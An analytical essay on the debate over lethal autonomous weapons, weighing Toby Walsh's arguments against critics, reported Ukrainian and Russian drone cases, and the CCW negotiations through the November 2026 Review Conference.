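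Suppose operators choose 100 targets, ten of them by mistake. The software rejects eight of the ten, but also five of the 90 lawful targets. The weapons then hit two mistaken targets instead of ten, and 85 lawful ones instead of 90. Even bad software cannot add a target that no human selected. This arrangement is Walsh's best answer to the American argument because it keeps much of the gain in precision and gives up only the machine's power to start an attack.

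The drawback is that a person must be able to see the target when choosing it. If an army's radio links fail before its drones reach the enemy, a machine that can only veto an attack is of no use to it.

### Galliott, sentry guns and wars between robots

The Australian robotics researcher Jai Galliott replied to the July 2015 letter in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). He made four arguments, none of which relied on precision, and Walsh answered each of them in The Conversation.

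Galliott began by arguing that no robot kills without human intervention, because people program it and a commander decides to use it. Walsh called this false and pointed to the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, which he said had an automatic mode that could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. Galliott was talking about the programming and deployment of a weapon, while Walsh was talking about the moment it selects and fires at a target. Galliott was right that people remain responsible for the machine, but this is also true of a landmine, and it doesn't establish that anyone assessed the particular person who was killed.

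Galliott's strongest point was that navies already had such weapons and nobody minded. The Phalanx gun on warships can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. He argued that people accept it because it works far out at sea, where there is almost no risk to civilians, and that states should therefore regulate where and how they use autonomous weapons. Walsh replied that the Phalanx is defensive and the letter covered only offensive weapons. He added that states can ban a weapon that already exists, as they did with landmines.

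The second half of that reply is correct, though in making it Walsh gives up the claim that the ban would be pre-emptive. His own example contradicts the first half. In the 2015 article he named the Korean sentry gun as the kind of offensive system he wanted to ban, yet a fixed gun guarding a border is plainly defensive. The relevant difference is that the sentry gun shoots at people and the Phalanx shoots at missiles. Walsh came closer to that distinction in 2023, when he suggested that states might agree more easily on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

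Galliott also thought the signatories were really afraid of sentient robots. Walsh correctly answered that the letter never mentions sentience.

Finally, Galliott called UN bans "virtually useless" because "bad guys" ignore them. Walsh replied that states had destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines and that stigma had limited the use of other banned weapons. In *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare* he added that states could deter violators without owning autonomous weapons, as they already do with chemical weapons. That is hard to reconcile with his later claim that only autonomous systems can defend against autonomous swarms. He can hold both views if defensive systems stay legal, but then the treaty depends on the distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which his sentry gun example had blurred.

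Other critics hoped that robots would fight only robots. Walsh replied that wars happen in towns, not on a separate "battlefield", and that terrorists would never agree to such a contest. The war in Ukraine has since shown that he was right about the towns, although it is between two states with large armies and he had more unequal wars in mind.

### A flash crash with weapons

By 2023 Walsh was also warning about unintended wars, which he compared to a stock-market "flash crash". On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by about nine per cent and recovered most of the loss in little more than half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and they can cancel trades afterwards, but Walsh pointed out that nobody can cancel the start of a war.

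Walsh imagined autonomous weapons facing each other across the Korean border. A drone on one side turns sharply to avoid a bird. The system on the other side classifies the turn as the start of an attack and fires. The first side's guns return fire, and its launchers then strike the position the shots came from. Each machine has followed its instructions, and the officers who might have recognised the mistake learn of it a minute after the exchange began.

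The comparison with automated trading is good on speed but weaker on what the machines are allowed to do. Trading firms let their programs trade freely, whereas a government can require a human order for the first shot or for any strike across the border. The danger is greatest where both sides have dropped that requirement because they fear being too slow, the same fear that drives the arms race. The war in Ukraine doesn't test this, because the two armies were already fighting when they began using AI, and a flash crash would have to happen between rivals at peace.

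### Who chose the target? The evidence to 2026

Reports from Ukraine often conflate AI-assisted targeting, where a person picks the target and software follows it, with autonomous selection, where the software both picks and follows the target.

Assisted targeting is well documented. In September, První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) described tests in which Ukraine's defence technology cluster Brave1 tried guidance systems from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without its pilot. Six manufacturers passed. Brave1 said that successful AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January, and that an operator still decides when to activate the autonomous mode. Walsh's 2023 line would probably allow these drones, since they resemble the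 Brimstone missile.

The operator's role in selecting a target can become very small. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic account of a system that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when "you may not even see" it yourself. An operator who approves a target they can't make out has selected it only in a formal sense.

Claims of autonomous selection are fewer and weaker:

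| Case | Who chose the target | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Possibly the weapon | A report to the UN Security Council |
| Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut, 2023 or 2024 | The drones, inside an area that people had set | A developer's account |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | The drone's software, according to Ukraine | Ukrainian examination of the wreckage |
| Brave1 tests, 2026 | The pilot | Results announced by Brave1 |

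Dawes wrote in *UN must ban ‘killer robot’* only that autonomous weapons "may have killed" people in Libya for the first time. The Bakhmut story comes from the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who spoke to New Scientist. According to the retelling by Сизов (2026) in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник*, the drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, searched for targets and decided by themselves to strike. Ukrainians later found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The drones are therefore a likely cause, but other weapons were in use around Bakhmut. The date is also uncertain, because Kokhanovskyi put the trial about two years before June 2026 but also during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit 2023 better. Шподарева (2026) reported more cautiously in *Без оператора і без зв’язку* that the drones "could have"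 killed people.

The Zaporizhzhia case has the best physical evidence. A small winged Russian drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined this and other wrecks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) adds that they found an Nvidia computing module and unencrypted object-recognition software. Ukraine has an obvious interest in making the accusation, but readable code is much better evidence than a flight path, and autonomous target selection is the most likely explanation.

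Walsh had predicted in 2018 that a wreck like this one would reveal little. "Capture a killer robot. Open it up," he wrote, and all you would learn is "Intel Inside". He was right that the chip would be off-the-shelf, but the software was not encrypted, so investigators also got a good idea of what the drone was looking for.

His forecasts that the weapons would soon be feasible and cheap, and that there would be an arms race, have held up well, but jamming is an additional cause of the race that he did not stress. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and a drone that has already locked on to its target can carry on without the link. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", 2026) explains why this may make jamming less effective. If the defenders jam the link further out, before the pilot has found a target, only a drone that finds its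 own target can still attack. Each side therefore has a reason to move from assisted to autonomous targeting even if the other has not, and McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes the war as hastening that move. The effects reach other countries too. An American company has collected more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to train military AI, according to Сизов.

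The weapons have not yet caused mass destruction. Drones have killed very large numbers of people in Ukraine, but people piloted most of them, and few deaths have been plausibly traced to a machine's own choice of target. Walsh expected the danger to come from terrorists and rogue states. None of the cases above involves a terrorist group. Russia, which banned him from the country in 2022 for criticising its military use of AI, is arguably a rogue state, but Ukraine is not. It is developing these systems to survive an invasion, and UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country in that position should weigh survival against ethics. Walsh's argument from the 2016 and 2017 talks provides no ready answer for a government that is losing people every day and believes that autonomous weapons would save some of them.

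## What the convention's member states decided, 2016 to 2026

On 15 April 2016, the day after the first briefing that listed Walsh on its programme, delegates in Geneva recommended that the Review Conference in December consider setting up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Fourteen governments had called for a ban by then, but the recommendation did not mention one. The group would explore options.

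The Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on 16 December 2016. States had already met informally three times, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The chairs of those meetings wrote the reports on their own authority, but a GGE has to agree on its report, so every state could now negotiate the text and veto its contents. Russia doubted that the talks should become formal so soon, but it did not block the decision.

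The GGE agreed on little at its first session in November 2017 beyond continuing its discussions. The group affirmed in its report that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, called the CCW the right forum, and recommended ten more days of meetings in 2018. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported, however, that a majority of states thought a legally binding instrument was the best option. Twenty-two states now supported a ban, while France and Germany proposed a political declaration.

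In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first, which the US Department of Defense (2020) quotes in its commentary, is that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. None of the eleven prohibits anything new, so a government that considered existing law sufficient could endorse them all without changing its plans. In a working paper that the United Nations (2019) circulated the same year, the United States argued that existing law was already a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons.

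### Deadlock and a smaller task

The group was due to give the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, a report on possible rules. It could not agree on one, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI adds that several delegations, especially India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft, so the chair issued it as a personal summary. Cuba wanted a ban and India did not, which suggests that the draft was losing support among both supporters and opponents of a ban.

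The conference therefore had little to build on. Many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, and the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records that the parties decided only that the group should continue its work. The group's next report, in July 2022, contained no prohibitions or regulations. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, blamed Russia in *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*. But the United States did not want a treaty either. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating one.

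In November 2023 the parties avoided the dispute by giving the GGE a smaller task. Over the next three years it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A Dutch official called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Austria could read "instrument" as a treaty and the United States could read it as guidelines, so both could work on the same paragraphs.

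### The General Assembly votes

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, so no country can veto its resolutions, though they do not bind states. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that year's draft resolution, cites the two earlier resolutions, of 22 December 2023 and 2 December 2024. States vote on each year's text twice, once in the First Committee, where every UN member has a seat, and again some weeks later in the plenary.

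| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | Plenary: for, against, abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Completion of the GGE's elements, with a view to future negotiations |

The totals vary partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. They are also poor evidence of support for a treaty, since a government can vote for a report or a consultation without supporting a treaty. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, while it opposed negotiations in Geneva, then voted against in 2025.

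On 29 October 2026, the First Committee made a more demanding request, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The text still used the word "instrument" rather than "treaty". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five opposing states as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

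### The text of September 2026

The GGE finished its elements on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings, and adopted its report by consensus. Its description of an autonomous weapon keeps the core of the December 2025 draft and refers to attacks that result in loss of life. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the documents, the description leaves out attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and timing. This seems to exclude the Brimstone missile but include a drone that hunts for vehicles for six hours.

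In April 2016 the United Kingdom objected that it was too soon to ban weapons that states could not define. Ten years later it welcomed a report with an agreed description of them, but two EU diplomats told Politico that it was still resisting binding rules that November. Walsh and the campaigners were therefore probably right that the missing definition was never the main obstacle.

The description has gaps. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, while the final text covers components "operating together". For example, a camera on a hill might spot a truck, software in another town might classify it as hostile, and the nearest of several launchers might fire. The next day, the system may use a different camera and launcher. On a literal reading, all of these components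 could be parts of an autonomous weapon, and a state might have to legally review its cameras.

The report also says that, to keep human judgement and control, armies should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against operators trusting the machine too much. The report was weakened mainly in its rules on which weapons to forbid. At a September meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Brazil complained that the language on prohibitions had become weaker and that references to reliability, predictability and traceability were gone. Austria said that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Løvold says the United States and Russia watered the report down. France was happier with the report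 and still found clear prohibitions in it.

In 2025, more than 40 states said in a joint paper that the draft at the time was enough to fulfil the mandate (United Nations, 2025). They accepted a weaker draft in 2026 because they wanted a consensus text to take to the Review Conference.

### The week of the Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened on 16 November 2026 with three proposals for what the GGE should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to negotiate a protocol within a year. They argued that states should negotiate the unresolved points rather than discuss them again. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject, had also proposed a protocol, but allowed two years for it.

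The United States wanted five more years and a non-binding document. It argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its 2017 argument about sparing civilians and said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
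| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. On the first morning it blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over the rights of observers. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they spent much of the week in private, informal talks.

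Løvold describes how the mandate was weakened. A clear majority had backed Schialer's protocol early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the text on the screen proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. By about two in the morning the word "protocol" had disappeared, and the group was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which would have left the legal form open. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

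Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 on Saturday 21 November, according to NPR (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final document, the GGE is to work out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The group will first meet on 1 March 2027.

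The new mandate is some progress, because it is for an instrument rather than elements of one, with two years to write it instead of three. But the GGE must adopt its recommendation by consensus, and the parties must then agree to act on it, so any state that opposes a protocol will have two more opportunities to stop one. The group failed at the first stage in 2021.

Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). Max Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue elsewhere (Future of Life Institute,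 *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026).

Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. In October it had said that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or specified no outcome, because it would waste resources. By that standard, the seven states should have refused this one. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries wanting rules had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

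### Who blocked the mandate?

The final document does not name the states that objected, and press accounts disagree. Stanciuc, relying on Politico, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. Jurist and Løvold blame both Russia and the United States. The Swissinfo article that Ziegler excerpts names the United States among the opponents. The two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

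These accounts can both be true if they describe different moments. Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" was probably the decisive one on the last night. The United States had opposed a binding result from the start, and might well have stopped Schialer's protocol if Russia had not blocked it. The other five may never have had to say how far they would go. So even if Russia had changed its mind, that alone would probably not have produced a treaty mandate.

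### Prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty now want it to prohibit certain autonomous weapons and limit how armies use the others. This approach was already common in 2022, when Stop Killer Robots reported that every proposal except Russia's combined prohibitions with regulations. The Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict, but the convention's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did not agree on either prohibition.

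This is a narrower demand than the Campaign's general ban, which Walsh supported at the 2016 briefings. If an army launched a munition to search for tanks in an empty square of farmland for twenty minutes, and no human approved the individual strike, the general ban would arguably cover it. The Red Cross proposal would allow it because the target is a vehicle and the time and area are limited. If the same munition searched for people carrying rifles, the proposed treaty would prohibit it regardless of the size of the area.

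Growth in support is hard to measure because the demand changed from a pre-emptive ban to a legally binding instrument. In April 2016, 14 states wanted a ban. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026, but not necessarily for the same thing. Its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* describes them as supporters, while Jurist describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The 98 could include states that want only modest limits on use. The campaign's count for a ban alone, which is the proper comparison with the 14, had reached 30 by 2020. Support for a ban had therefore roughly doubled in four years, and the much larger coalition formed around a weaker demand.

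Walsh had anticipated some of this in his 2023 evidence to the House of Lords. He said that Russia was exploiting the consensus rule and that he expected narrower agreements sooner than a general ban. He suggested prohibiting autonomous weapons aimed at people and keeping autonomy out of nuclear weapons systems.

Walsh has been partly right about the nuclear case. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement, not a treaty, but the United States and China agreed on it outside the CCW. The GGE left his other suggestion, a prohibition on targeting people, out of its text. Walsh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 outcome.

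### A treaty without the objectors

One way to get around a veto starts with a conference, which a majority of the CCW's parties can call under Article 8. Panama suggested in September that states explore this. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said in some form that they were ready to negotiate, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128. But some of the 66 might be unwilling to force a conference on the others. The consensus practice would also apply at the conference, so supporters could start a negotiation this way but not finish it over an objection.

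The landmine and cluster-munition treaties avoided that problem. In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa and challenged them to sign a ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated among themselves under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Norway later took the same route with cluster munitions.

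The General Assembly offers a third route to a treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within days. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

A new forum could also address more of Walsh's concerns. Stop Killer Robots (2022) complained that some states insisted on limiting CCW discussions to humanitarian law, and argued that a separate treaty process could also cover human rights and ethics. Negotiators in a new forum could also discuss the spread of the weapons to terrorists and police forces, which was closer to the theme of the 2015 letter.

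The objection is that the states most able to build the weapons would stay out. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster-munition treaty. At the September meeting Singapore argued that a binding instrument would hardly be effective without the states with significant capabilities. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, also warned against moving the talks. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without Japan's neighbours would bind Japan and leave North Korean, Russian and Chinese weapons unregulated.

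Countries that have not joined a treaty sometimes still respond to it. Although the United States never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, it hardly used them after 1991. But in 2024 it decided to supply them to Ukraine, which had joined the ban, so its restraint weakened when an ally was in serious trouble.

Singapore's argument for keeping the talks in the CCW was stronger before November 2026. Staying there makes sense if the major powers might eventually accept binding rules, but the United States and Russia have both said they see no need for any. A treaty made elsewhere would still give its members common rules for what they build, buy and export. Joining would be easy for a state with no plans for such weapons, but much harder for one like Poland or Japan, which would have to decide whether to give up weapons its likely enemies were keeping.
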